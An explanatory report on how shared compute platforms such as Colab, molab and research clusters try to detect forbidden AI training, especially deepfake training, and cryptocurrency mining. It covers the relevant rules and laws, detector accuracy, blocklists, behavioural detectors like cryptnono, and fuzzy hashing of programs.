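# Detecting prohibited AI training code on shared compute platforms

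## What is banned, and what a provider can see

A shared compute platform lets many people run their own code on machines that belong to someone else. Companies sell access by the hour, universities give it to staff and students, and some firms and non-profits offer a small amount for free. The organisation that runs the platform is the provider, and a user is a tenant. Much of the demand comes from artificial intelligence, because AI models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are expensive to own but fairly easy to rent.

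Providers forbid some uses of their machines, such as mining cryptocurrency or cracking passwords. Some also forbid certain AI work, most often anything involving deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic pictures, video or sound of real people. To enforce such a rule, a provider has to pick out the forbidden job from many permitted ones, using what it can see of the code, data, hardware and account.

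Training means using data to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is a short round of training on an existing model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because the tenant trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Inference is running a finished model without changing it. Much of the technical work on detection is about distinguishing training from inference, and the different demands they put on a machine provide some evidence. But most bans concern the purpose of the training, and training a deepfake model involves much the same arithmetic as training a model to recognise tumours.

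### What each kind of platform exposes

How much a provider can see depends mainly on who controls the operating system. The table shows what a provider can technically see on the common kinds of platform. Contracts and privacy law determine whether it may look, and many providers look at far less than they could.

| Platform | Source code | Running processes | Stored data | Hardware readings | Account records |
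|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted notebook | The notebook file | Yes, on machines the provider manages | Files on the machine and in linked storage | Yes | Sign-in account, payment if any |
| Public research hub | Notebooks and files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often an institutional login and a stated project |
| University cluster | Job scripts and files on shared disks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Known identity, project, job history |
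| Rented virtual machine | Only by opening the tenant's disk | Only with software inside the machine | Disk contents, unless the tenant encrypts them | Power and network traffic; GPU activity often only from inside | Payment and usage |
| Rented whole machine | Not in normal operation | Not in normal operation | Not in normal operation | Power, temperature, network traffic | Payment, usage, often a signed contract |
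| Managed fine-tuning service | The provider's own training code | Yes | The uploaded data and the resulting weights | Yes | Payment, usage, sometimes a stated purpose |

Google Colab, for example, is a hosted notebook service that offers some free GPU time. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions* for Colab (April 2026 edition), Colab stores notebooks in Google Drive and runs their code in a virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical one with others) private to the tenant's account. A notebook contains the text, code, output and comments, but not the libraries and files that the code brings into the virtual machine. Three lines in a notebook can therefore start a program of many thousands of lines that appears nowhere in the notebook. A provider that reads only notebooks sees the instruction to fetch the program and has to infer what the program contains.

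Tenants who use Colab's built-in AI assistant expose more to Google, which collects their prompts, the related code and the output. Human reviewers may read this material, but Google says it is stored in a form that no longer identifies who supplied it, so it is a poor basis for action against a particular account. A tenant can also connect a Colab notebook to their own machine, in which case Google has the notebook but cannot see the hardware.

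In some ways, providers can see more on university clusters than on any other platform. Tenants submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that allots machines to users in turn, and the scheduler records who requested GPUs, how many, and for how long. Administrators control the operating system on every machine and can list its processes. They also tend to know each tenant's department.

Providers can see much less of what happens on rented virtual machines. The provider controls the layer beneath the tenant's operating system, but it commonly hands the whole GPU over to the tenant, and then only software inside the tenant's machine can read the usual utilisation counters. The provider still has coarse telemetry, which consists of routine hardware readings, such as the server's power draw, that do not show the code or the data. Some newer chips also encrypt a tenant's memory so that the provider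 cannot read it, which vendors sell as confidential computing. When the tenant rents a whole machine, there may be no provider software on it.

In a managed fine-tuning service, the tenant uploads examples and chooses a base model, and the provider runs its own training code. The provider therefore knows that the job is training. It also holds the complete data set and the finished weights, so it has everything it needs to judge the job's purpose, provided that it examines the data and weights.

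### What happens in a training step

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the machine runs a small batch of examples through the model's layers, and a formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the target. In the backward pass, the machine works back through the layers and computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The weight update then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Inference uses only forward passes.

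The cost of all this follows from a short piece of bookkeeping. Let N be the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D the number of tokens, the small pieces into which a model's input is cut, such as fragments of words or patches of an image. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so

forward pass ≈ 2ND operations.

The backward pass has two jobs of that size. It must work out how the loss depends on each layer's inputs, in order to carry the calculation back to the layer before, and how the loss depends on the layer's weights, in order to know what to change. Each costs about 2ND, which gives 4ND for the backward pass and

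training ≈ 2ND + 4ND = 6ND operations.

The weight update hardly counts. It takes a handful of operations per weight once per batch, and a batch usually contains thousands of tokens.

For example, a tenant might fine-tune a one-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens, going through them once. The forward passes need 2 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the full training needs 6 × 10¹⁶. On a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, the training takes 600 seconds, or ten minutes.

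These estimates apply to common designs in which each parameter acts on each token. They leave out part of the computation for long inputs. Training takes more than 6ND operations if the program saves memory by repeating part of the forward pass, and fewer if it uses LoRA. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed, so the machine can skip calculating how to change them, but it must still propagate the loss back through the layers. The total is about 4ND, plus a small amount for the added weights.

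Even a perfect count of operations would not tell a provider whether a job was training or inference. The 6 × 10¹⁶ operations in the example could equally be inference over thirty million tokens. The provider would have to recognize training by its pattern, for example by the memory a training job needs to hold intermediate results until the backward pass uses them.

### Bans by purpose, by size and by activity

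A ban by purpose forbids training for a particular purpose, such as making deepfakes, or sexual images of real people or of children. The training step itself doesn't show whether the purpose is forbidden. Someone who trains a face-swapping model on their own face for a film may run the same code on the same hardware as someone who trains it on a classmate's face to humiliate her. The evidence has to come from the data, the particular software, the finished model or what the tenant does elsewhere. Some of it, such as evidence of consent, may not be on the platform at all.

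A ban or duty based on size applies above some number of operations, whatever their purpose. The provider can bound the total from the number of GPUs and the hours of use. Reaching 10²⁶ operations, the best-known threshold in American policy, would take ten thousand of the GPUs in the example above about three years. No provider would overlook a customer that large, but if the customer splits the work among several providers, each one sees only part of the total.

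A ban by activity forbids all training on a service meant only for inference. For this type of ban only, a detector that distinguishes training from inference is in principle enough to identify violations.

Prohibited training jobs differ so much in size that it is hard for one rule to cover what another bans. The ten-minute job in the example is about 1.7 billion times smaller than one of 10²⁶ operations, and fine-tuning an image model on a few dozen photographs of one person takes roughly as little computation as the ten-minute job. A size threshold low enough to catch that fine-tuning would also catch practically every student who trains a model for a course.

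### The rules of Colab and molab

Google forbids "creating deepfakes" on all the Colab machines it manages, paid and free, according to the April 2024 edition of its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It also forbids cryptocurrency mining, password cracking, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a website with traffic to knock it offline), file hosting, and using several accounts to get around restrictions. The FAQ's restrictions are contractually binding because Google's additional terms for Colab (2024) require tenants to agree to them.

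It is uncertain whether the deepfake entry still stands in 2026, so the 2024 wording is best treated as the last confirmed version. Google's April 2026 edition still prohibits "abusive actions" on managed machines and still refers to a list, but independent confirmation of the individual entries is hard to find. Hivenet's *Google Colab GPU usage limits* (2026), a guide from a company that sells competing GPU time, reviewed Colab's documentation on 20 August 2026 and repeats several of the bans without mentioning deepfakes. It concentrates on the free tier, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

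The software company marimo explicitly prohibits "creating deepfakes" on molab, its hosted notebook service. Under its *molab restrictions on use* (2026), updated on 24 June 2026, marimo may ban an account without notice for this or for creating any "subjectively problematic media content", a phrase that leaves nearly everything to the company's judgement. A suspended tenant has 14 days to appeal, after which marimo permanently deletes the account and its data.

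Both companies ban *creating* deepfakes, but neither rule mentions training. This omission matters little for older face-swapping programs, because the tenant must train a model on the faces before the program can produce any frames. It matters more when a tenant fine-tunes a general image model and downloads the weights without generating anything on the platform. A provider would probably treat that as a breach too, but the wording is unclear.

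Both lists also contain bans on particular activities, or something close to them. Colab's free tier excludes "chess training", the only entry on either list that names training, along with remote control of the machine and programs that replace the notebook with another web interface. On molab, marimo may end any notebook used for non-interactive jobs, and a long unattended training run would seem to fit that description whatever it trains. Google lifts the free-tier restrictions for tenants who pay, which suggests that they are meant to ration free computing. The deepfake rule may have had a partly similar motive. When Google introduced it in 2022, affecting users of the face-swapping program DeepFaceLab, TechRadar's *Google is cracking down hard on deepfakes* raised the possibility that hobbyists were using too much free computing time.

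### What the law requires

The EU now has its own purpose ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced it by amending the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

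This covers much less than the platforms' term "deepfakes". It excludes a face-swapped politician in a comedy sketch, nude images of people who do not exist, non-realistic art, and anything to which the depicted adult has freely and explicitly agreed. The part on child abuse material exempts activities that national law permits, and the legislators give testing AI systems for compliance as an example. So a job whose data looks incriminating might, in rare cases, be a lawful safety test.

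The Act prohibits placing a banned system on the market, putting it into service or using it, but does not prohibit training in itself. The legislators added in recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, that the ban should not stop developers from building the technical capability to generate or manipulate images. The Act's term for such a developer is "provider", which does not mean the provider of a compute platform. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that developers become liable if the system is intended to produce the forbidden material, or if its design, training or functions make that result foreseeable and reproducible and they have no adequate safeguards against it. How someone trained a model can therefore be evidence of a prohibited act.

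The bans may not fully cover people who train a system and keep it to themselves. The definitions that accompany the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Prohibited AI Practices* count supplying a system for one's own use as "putting into service", but they exclude anyone acting in a personal, non-professional capacity from "deployer", the Act's word for a user. A hobbyist who makes such images at home therefore seems to escape the ban on use but might still come under the ban on putting into service. The European Commission's draft guidelines on how the bans apply, open for comment until 8 January 2027, may clear this up. Recital 15 allows criminal law to cover the same conduct either way.

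On a plain reading, the new bans put no direct duty on a company that only rents out GPUs, because it neither develops the AI system nor uses it. A managed fine-tuning service that supplies its own image model faces more legal risk, since it may count as the developer. Recital 12 lists abuse detection and usage restrictions among the safeguards a developer might need. The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law on online intermediaries, protects hosts from liability for illegal content they don't know about, and it forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what tenants store.

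The first enforcement targeted distribution. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the day the ban took effect, the Commission sent requests for information about "nudification" apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. But nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still reachable that day, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed national authorities to enforce the Act.

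As introduced to Parliament in February 2025, Britain's Crime and Policing Bill makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Fine-tuning a model for that purpose would be "making" or "adapting" on any natural reading, so under this wording the offence is complete before the model produces an image. A provider with British tenants also needs to check when the offence takes effect.

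Legal rules based on the size of a training run have so far required developers to report large runs but have not prohibited them. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to notify the US government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, requiring developers to notify the Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Both rules put the duty on the developer, not the owner of the machines. A provider that stops a deepfake training job is therefore usually acting on its own terms of service, and must be able to defend the decision to a tenant who may have broken no law.

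### How to measure a detector

That makes it a serious mistake either to miss a forbidden job or to flag a permitted one, and no single number measures both. Recall is the share of forbidden jobs that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted jobs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged jobs that are forbidden, so it determines how often staff reviewing alerts find a forbidden job.

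Suppose a platform runs 10,000 jobs in a week, of which 3,000 train a model, and 30 of those train a deepfake model in breach of the rules. A detector that recognises training without error flags all 3,000. Measured against the ban, its recall is 100%, its false-positive rate is about 30% (2,970 of the 9,970 permitted jobs) and its precision is 1%. The flagged jobs that reach staff therefore include 99 permitted jobs for each banned one.

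Now suppose a detector that looks for deepfake training specifically, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 27 forbidden jobs and about 100 permitted ones, for a precision of 21%. If the platform had only 3 forbidden jobs that week instead of 30, the same detector would have a precision of under 3%. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and a share p of forbidden jobs among all jobs,

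precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

Researchers can measure r and f in a laboratory, but the share p depends on the platform, and the provider seldom knows it. A provider can therefore learn very little about its own alerts from a precision figure measured in an experiment where half the jobs were forbidden.

A detector's score also depends on what the researchers tested it on. A detector that learns from recordings of ten models and is tested on new recordings of the same ten may only be recognising those models. In a held-out test, the researchers exclude an entire model, machine or kind of disguise from the data the detector learns from, then test the detector on it. Held-out scores are usually lower, but they are the ones to ask for, because every day tenants bring providers models that nobody has recorded before.

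## Matching code and commands against a list

People who make deepfakes often use free, ready-made programs, so a provider can search for those programs by name. In blocklist matching, the provider compares a tenant's code, file names or commands with a list of known forbidden ones. The provider can learn more about a job's purpose from a match than from any test for training, because a program written to swap faces has few other uses. However, a match doesn't show whether the people depicted gave consent.

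### From the notebook to the match

A tenant's notebook might have three cells. The first downloads a face-swapping program, the second installs the packages it needs, and the third starts the training. Each step leaves text that the provider can search if it has access.

The provider can read the notebook's cells, which contain the download address, before anything runs. After the download, it can also search the program's files on the virtual machine's disk. Installing the packages produces a list of their names and version numbers, but this list is weak evidence because a face-swapping program relies mostly on the same general image and AI libraries as other projects. When the last cell starts the program, the operating system creates a process and keeps its full command line, which consists of the program's name and its arguments, such as the action to perform and the folders to use.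 Code that runs inside the notebook's own process creates no new command line, so the provider can check only the cells and the files.

The matching software usually puts the text into a standard form, for example by ignoring capitals, and then searches it for each banned string. A search for the string anywhere in the text will find a program's name in the middle of a long web address, but it will also find accidental matches, such as "examiner" and "mineral" when the list contains "miner". Accepting only whole words removes those two errors but misses a banned name that someone has joined to another word.

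The provider can compare file hashes against those of banned files. A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from the whole content of a file. Two different files practically never share one, so a match is close to proof that the file is the banned one. But changing a single character changes the hash entirely, so some detectors use fuzzy hashes, which stay similar after small edits.

A provider can do all this for every command on every machine with very little compute. It then has to choose whether to respond to a match by warning the tenant, alerting staff, ending the process, or banning the account.

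### DeepFaceLab on Colab

Google added "creating deepfakes" to Colab's forbidden activities in May 2022 without announcing it. A developer of the face-swapping program DeepFaceLab noticed when he tried to train a model there. TechRadar reported that he received a message that he might be "executing code that is disallowed" and that this could restrict his future use of Colab. TechRadar called this an error message, while The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in Colab* called it a warning, and neither made clear whether the program could keep running.

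FaceSwap, another free program for the same purpose, did not trigger this message. If Google had recognised face-swap training from its computations, or from the faces in the data, it would probably have caught both programs. This suggests that Google was detecting DeepFaceLab specifically, perhaps from its name, files or download address. The Decoder noted that FaceSwap was much less widely used, which would explain why a list might omit it.

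This inference is based on a few users' reports from the first weeks of the ban, and Google never confirmed it. According to eMarketer's *Google takes a stand on deepfake AI, bans training models in lab*, a Google spokesperson said only that the company had "automated systems that detect and prohibit many types of abuse", and declined to give specifics that might help people evade them. Later editions of Google's FAQ give no details either.

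Outsiders also disagreed about Google's motive. TechRadar thought ethics was the obvious explanation, since deepfakes are used for fake news and fake revenge pornography, but suggested that Google might just have wanted its free GPUs back. Matt Tora, a FaceSwap developer, told The Decoder that he did not think the reason was ethical. He thought Google meant Colab for AI researchers, not for mass training of deepfake models, and he found the decision understandable even though it removed a free way to try his program.

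In 2022, The Decoder could not tell whether the ban applied to paid plans, but by April 2024 Google was applying it to them too, so saving free GPU time can't fully explain the ban. But the same list also bans torrent downloads and file hosting for everyone, so being on it doesn't show that Google had an ethical objection either.

How good the list has to be depends on the provider's motive. A provider that wants to save GPU time can do well by blocking the most popular program, which probably uses most of that time. For a provider that wants to prevent harm, missing the less popular program is much more serious, because one person can use it to humiliate a classmate just as effectively.

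Later Colab messages have been no easier to interpret. In *Google Colab*, a thread on the forum of the file-copying program rclone, several free-tier users reported that Colab had disconnected them for running disallowed code. The message offered an appeal but did not identify the code. One user first suspected heavy network traffic and then the lack of interactive work. Another said the message appeared even when they had connected their storage without copying anything, which would suggest that rclone itself triggered it. Each explanation fits at least some of the reports.

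### Cryptnono's two detectors

More is publicly known about cryptnono, an open-source tool that finds and stops cryptocurrency miners. It runs on mybinder.org, a free service that opens public notebooks in a browser, and on the notebook hubs that the non-profit 2i2c operates for research and education. 2i2c's *Cryptnono for preventing cryptomining abuse* describes mining as the most common security threat to hubs that are broadly open to the public. Cryptnono has one detector that looks for the behaviour of a particular kind of miner and another that matches command lines against a list.

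The behavioural detector finds software that mines Monero, a cryptocurrency that people mine on ordinary processors. *Detecting Monero miners with bpftrace* (Kuznetsov, 2022) explains why this software is so easy to recognise. A miner guesses answers until one meets a condition set by the currency's rules, then sends it to the other computers on the network, which check it. In Monero, each guess involves running small, randomly generated programs. These keep changing the processor's rounding mode, the setting that determines whether results are rounded up, down or to the nearest value. Most other software leaves this setting alone.

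Kuznetsov tested the idea on a small cluster where he had installed a popular miner. His short script read each process's rounding mode when the processor switched to another process. Many processes were using the same arithmetic hardware, and the miner was not the heaviest user, but it was the only one with an unusual rounding mode.

A miner can't avoid this by leaving out the instruction that changes the mode. A valid answer requires running eight of the random programs in a row, and Monero's rules fix how miners generate them. A miner who removed the instruction would get wrong answers, which the rest of the network would reject. Kuznetsov at first wrote that miners could leave it out, but one of the project's maintainers corrected him.

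2i2c turns this detector on by default on all its hubs. It says the false-positive rate is very low, which is plausible, but gives no figure. It describes the method as official guidance from the Monero project, but links to Kuznetsov's article, whose test involved one miner on one cluster. Some scientific software deliberately changes the rounding mode to put bounds on numerical errors, and such software is likely to run on a research hub.

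The command-line detector uses ordinary blocklist matching. It checks the full command line of every new process, however the tenant started it, for banned strings and kills the process if it finds one, usually within about a second. According to 2i2c's *Enable stronger anti-crypto abuse features for a hub*, the tool logs the command, the string that matched and the tenant's container (the isolated environment in which their code runs), and its reason whenever it deliberately spares a process. Staff use the log to find out why a process was killed and to correct the list, which 2i2c encrypts so that miners cannot read it.

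2i2c says this detector may produce false positives, so it enables the detector only on clusters with at least one hub that outsiders can use freely. However, in its instructions for testing the detector, 2i2c says that it is enabled on all hubs. Neither document has a clear date. 2i2c planned to extend the detector to every hub once the list had matured, and may have done so since.

Restricting an imperfect detector to open hubs makes sense, because miners are a larger share of the jobs there. Suppose the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On an open hub where one job in 50 is mining, its precision is

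(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.98) ≈ 95%.

On a hub with a login, where perhaps one job in 10,000 is mining, the same formula gives about 8%. So about eleven of every twelve processes the detector killed without human review would belong to innocent researchers.

Other defences against abuse also rely on behaviour. Modal's *How to catch crypto miners using syscall signatures* (2024) describes how the company, which rents out GPUs, detects miners from their system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. Modal disables the mining job and then bans the account. 2i2c's *Combating tcp scanning on mybinder.org with the tcpflowkiller* describes a tool that the cryptnono project added against port scanning, in which a program probes other computers for ways in. The tool kills processes that behave like scanners, whatever their names.

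### Why lists fail

FaceSwap's absence from Google's presumed list illustrates the method's most basic weakness. A provider can't match a forbidden program until someone has found it and added it to the list, and code that a tenant wrote privately may never be added.

Names are also easy to change. In *Bitcoin mining (abuse/security)*, a discussion among people who run notebook hubs, one operator described a miner that ran under the name of an ordinary program. When the operator blocked the address of the mining pool, the server the miner worked through, the attacker moved the pool to a new address. Another participant called blacklists "whack-a-mole". But the attacks stopped, at least for the time being, after the operator blocked the second address. In an early reply, someone who helped run another service said that blocking known pools seemed to keep miners away, and thought that giving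 each user little computing power also helped. So a weak list can still be useful against people who have little to gain.

The participant who called blacklists "whack-a-mole" recommended using an allowlist instead, which blocks every outside address except approved ones. This works reasonably well against mining, because a list of research sites would not include a mining pool. It would do much less against deepfake programs, which tenants can download from the same code-hosting sites as their legitimate software. The operator who took up the suggestion put GitHub, the largest of these sites, among the first candidates for approval.

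More determined miners change more than a name. Netlify, a web-hosting company, described a mining campaign that used seven code repositories in its recent waves and changed the way it launched its software several times, probably to avoid detection. The miners still had to specify where to send their earnings, so Netlify could trace the campaign back to about July 2021 by its wallet addresses (the account numbers that received the money).

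Lists also flag legitimate users, because lawful programs can share words with forbidden ones. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring cloud systems, lets customers exempt particular sources from its mining alerts because some organisations run lawful cryptocurrency services. For deepfakes, the clearest case is detection research. A student building a deepfake detector might have "deepfake" in every folder name and might run DeepFaceLab to produce examples to train it on. Doing this on Colab would arguably break the rule as written, but few people would consider it the abuse the rule is meant to stop.

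Fixing one of these problems tends to worsen another. If the provider adds broader strings to catch renamed programs and new versions, it will flag more permitted jobs. If it narrows the strings to reduce these false alarms, users can get forbidden programs through with fewer changes.

### Requiring more than one signal

In 2026, Datadog stopped treating a command line as enough evidence of cryptocurrency mining by itself. Its rule *Crypto miner process observed* raised an alert when a process started with arguments typical of mining software. In a notice dated 15 April, Datadog deprecated the rule in favour of one that combines several signals. A later version of the notice is dated 15 May, so the exact date of the change is uncertain. Datadog did the same with other rules that each relied on one signal, including *DNS lookup for cryptocurrency mining pool*.

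Datadog's replacement, *Cryptomining attack chain detected*, still uses suspicious arguments as evidence, but even its lowest alert also requires contact with a known mining pool. The severity rises if the software has set itself to restart after a reboot, and rises again if it has also changed processor settings to mine faster.

Combining two signals can greatly raise precision. The detector in the earlier example flags 27 of 30 forbidden jobs and about 100 permitted ones. Suppose the provider adds a second signal with the same recall of 90% and false-positive rate of 1%, and flags a job only if both signals are present. If the two make their errors independently, recall falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the false-positive rate falls to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%. The provider then flags about 24 forbidden jobs and one permitted job, so precision rises from 21% to 96%.

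Independence is a strong assumption, however. A provider might look for a face-swapping program together with a large folder of faces, and the student building a deepfake detector would have both. If both signals always wrongly flagged the same permitted jobs, the provider would still flag about 100 of them and would miss three forbidden jobs that one signal would have caught. Requiring a second signal also gives evaders another way to avoid detection. The attacker on the notebook hub ran a private pool, which a list of known pools would probably not contain. Datadog calls its new rule "higher-fidelity", but it publishes no error rates that would let a customer check.

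### How far the mining precedent goes

Cryptocurrency mining is a useful precedent because providers have fought it on the same kinds of platform, against tenants who try to hide it. But it is an easier problem, because a platform that bans mining bans all of it, and the provider only has to establish what the program does. With deepfakes, the provider also has to find out whose face is in the data and, under some rules, whether that person agreed.

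Miners also have much less freedom to change their software than people training deepfake models. Everyone who mines Monero must perform the same calculation, because other computers check the result, and miners must stay connected to the network to be paid. A tenant training a deepfake model can rewrite the program or use a general image model instead, because nobody checks how the model was made. The tenant can judge the result by eye, and training needs no outside connection once the data is on the machine. The backward pass is hard to do without, but training an ordinary image classifier uses it too, so its presence doesn't show that the training is prohibited.

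Stopping a job after it has started is also less effective against prohibited training than against cryptocurrency mining. A miner earns money only while it runs, so a provider that kills it after ten minutes removes most of the incentive to run it on the platform. Someone fine-tuning a model on photographs of one person may have finished and downloaded the weights by then.

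## Recognising code that has been changed

Changing one character in a forbidden program is enough to get it past a list of cryptographic hashes, because every part of a file affects every part of its hash. The change flips about half of the hash's bits, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect. This makes it very hard to forge a file with a chosen hash, but it also means that comparing hashes can't show that two files are nearly identical.

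### How a fuzzy hash works

A fuzzy hash preserves some of a file's structure. According to *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025), SSDeep is one of the most common tools for making fuzzy hashes and was adapted from spamsum, a tool for fingerprinting email.

SSDeep slides a small window along the file and cuts the file into chunks wherever the characters in the window meet a fixed condition. After a tenant adds a line, the later cuts still fall at the same points in the text, so only the chunks around the edit change. If SSDeep cut after every thousand characters instead, one extra character near the start would shift all the later cuts and change every chunk. SSDeep then hashes each chunk separately and joins the results into one short string, with one character per chunk.

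To compare two files, SSDeep counts the edits needed to turn one string into the other. An edit can insert, delete or replace a character, or swap two neighbours, and the smallest possible number of edits is the Damerau-Levenshtein distance. Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, set out the calculation (HPC is high-performance computing, the work of supercomputers and clusters). Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other, with d(0, 0) = 0. Then d(i, j) is the smallest of

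- d(i − 1, j) + 1, for a deletion
- d(i, j − 1) + 1, for an insertion
- d(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the two last characters differ
- d(i − 2, j − 2) + 1, if the last two characters of one string are those of the other in reverse order.

For example, swapping 7 and M and adding X at the end turns KQ7MRT into KQM7RTX. Each edit counts as 1, so the distance is 2. If a swap did not count as a single edit, the distance would be 3. Dividing by the length of the longer string gives a simple similarity score of 100 × (1 − 2/7) ≈ 71. SSDeep uses a different scaling, but its score also runs from 0, for no detectable similarity, to 100, for a complete match.

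Jakobsche and Ciorba compared versions 43.1 and 46.0 of OpenMalaria, a program for simulating malaria epidemics. The two versions were built with different compilers, which translate source code into machine code. The fuzzy hashes of their function and variable names had a similarity score of 79.

A score of 79 does not mean a 79% chance that two programs are related. *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026), a proposal for blocklists that use fuzzy hashes, points out that the provider has to decide what score counts as a match, and that the method's accuracy depends on this threshold. Low scores are especially hard to interpret. *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY* (2026), a study of compiled programs in many versions, tested TLSH, another fuzzy hash. Similarity averaged 0.277 between versions of the same software package and 0.002 between different packages. So fuzzy hashes rarely give unrelated programs high scores,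 but they often give related programs fairly low scores too.

### A test on scientific software

Jakobsche and Ciorba tested whether fuzzy hashes could identify the programs on sciCORE, a cluster at the University of Basel. They collected 5,333 executable files from 92 applications, mostly for biology, chemistry and physics. For each file, they computed separate fuzzy hashes of its raw contents, its readable text, and its function and variable names. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify the application from the similarities between hashes.

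The researchers held 19 applications out of the training data entirely, and the classifier was supposed to label their files "unknown". It achieved a macro F1 score of 90%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and the macro version averages this over the applications, giving rare and common ones equal weight.

The result for the held-out applications matters more to a provider looking for unfamiliar software. The classifier labelled 75% of their 852 files "unknown" and wrongly assigned the rest to known applications. The "unknown" label was correct 92% of the time, which implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the files from familiar applications. Raising the confidence threshold for naming an application would catch more unknown files but also cause more false alarms. A few of the errors weren't real, because the cluster had one program installed under both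 "Augustus" and "AUGUSTUS", and the researchers' random split put one name among the known applications and the other among the unknown.

Function and variable names accounted for 79% of the total importance in the classifier's decisions, compared with 7% for the raw contents. Programmers tend to keep these names from one version to the next, while a different compiler can change bytes throughout the file. *EXHIB* (2026), a benchmark for comparing compiled functions, also warns that fuzzy hashes of raw files are too sensitive to small edits and compiler settings. However, the method doesn't work on programs that lack a table of names, which software makers often remove to save space.

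The 90% figure measures how well the classifier handles new versions of legitimate software. The data contained no malicious programs, and nobody had tried to disguise any of the programs.

### SIREN on the LUMI supercomputer

A year later, *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) tested fuzzy hashing on programs that people were running on LUMI, a European supercomputer with about 200 active users a month. The monitoring tool it describes, also called SIREN, adds a small library to the shared libraries that the operating system normally loads when a program starts. This library records details of the program and sends them to a database. The database holds fuzzy hashes of the program and not the program itself, which gives the tenant some privacy.

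Twelve volunteers used SIREN between December 2024 and March 2025. It recorded 13,448 jobs and 2,317,859 processes, but the test was narrower than these totals suggest. One volunteer submitted 11,782 of the jobs, and almost all the processes were system commands, such as those that create and delete folders. Only 9,042 processes ran programs from the volunteers' own folders.

The researchers could label nearly all of those programs from their file or folder names. One program had an uninformative name, so they compared six of its fuzzy hashes with those of the labelled programs. The closest match was a copy of "icon", which scored 100 on all six. The program's shared libraries included some for climate modelling, which supported the label.

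An ordinary cryptographic hash could also have found that perfect match, so the other close matches better show what fuzzy hashing adds. All ten of the closest matches were copies of icon. Six of them scored 0 on the raw file but 82 on the function names, so a provider that hashed only the raw file would have missed them.

SIREN misses some programs. A statically linked program contains its own copies of its libraries, so the operating system doesn't load any for it, including SIREN's. A provider that controls the disk could still hash the program's file, because the gap comes from how SIREN collects data, not from fuzzy hashing. SIREN also collected nothing from programs inside containers. The trial's more serious limitation is that volunteers had to switch SIREN on for their own jobs, so someone hiding a forbidden program would be unlikely to have taken part.

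### Why Python is harder

Most AI training code is in Python. When a tenant runs a Python script, the operating system runs the interpreter, a general program that reads the script and carries it out. Two tenants, one training a tumour classifier and the other a deepfake model, may therefore be running the same executable file, with the same hash. Jakobsche and Ciorba's classifier could not tell such programs apart.

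SIREN gets around this by making a fuzzy hash of the script itself and listing the Python packages that the interpreter has loaded into memory. In the LUMI trial, three volunteers ran 23,316 Python processes but no more than 38 different scripts, so a provider could have reviewed every script once and recognised most later runs.

The package list gives a rough idea of the work. All three volunteers loaded some basic packages, but only some loaded packages for numerical computing. On a GPU platform, a deep-learning package would show that the job probably involves a neural network. It would not distinguish training from inference or reveal what any training was for.

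Like notebooks, scripts can be only a few lines long and leave the training to a public library. A fuzzy hash of so few lines gives little to compare, and a match on the library is weak evidence because thousands of other people use it. A notebook may have no script file, only cells. But Python scripts are readable source code, so a provider willing to look at them can analyse what they do instead of just hashing them.

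### Comparing the structure of programs

Researchers who look for copied code refer to similar pieces of code as "clones" and sort them into four types. Type 1 clones are exact copies. Type 2 clones use different names, and Type 3 clones also have some statements changed, added or removed. Type 4 clones do the same thing but are structured differently.

One way to find clones that aren't exact copies is to parse the code, or work out its grammatical structure. A parser can represent a program as a syntax tree, in which a loop, for instance, is a branch with the repeated statements beneath it. JPlag, a tool that universities use to detect plagiarism, turns the parsed program into a sequence of tokens such as "start of loop" and "function call". It leaves out names, so renaming everything has no effect. JPlag then looks for long runs of tokens that two programs have in common and reports what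 share of each program they cover.

In *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, Sağlam and Schmid (2025) measured how well this works against automated disguise. They made more than four million comparisons of student programs, with and without two countermeasures. One removes statements that have no effect and puts the rest in a standard order. The other joins matching stretches of code separated by small gaps. The table gives the range of median similarity scores across the sets of programs tested.

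| Pair of programs | JPlag alone | With both countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated student programs | 0–16% | 7–17% |
| Original and copy with useless statements added | 5–20% | 74–100% |
| Original and automatically restructured copy | 14–35% | 25–41% |
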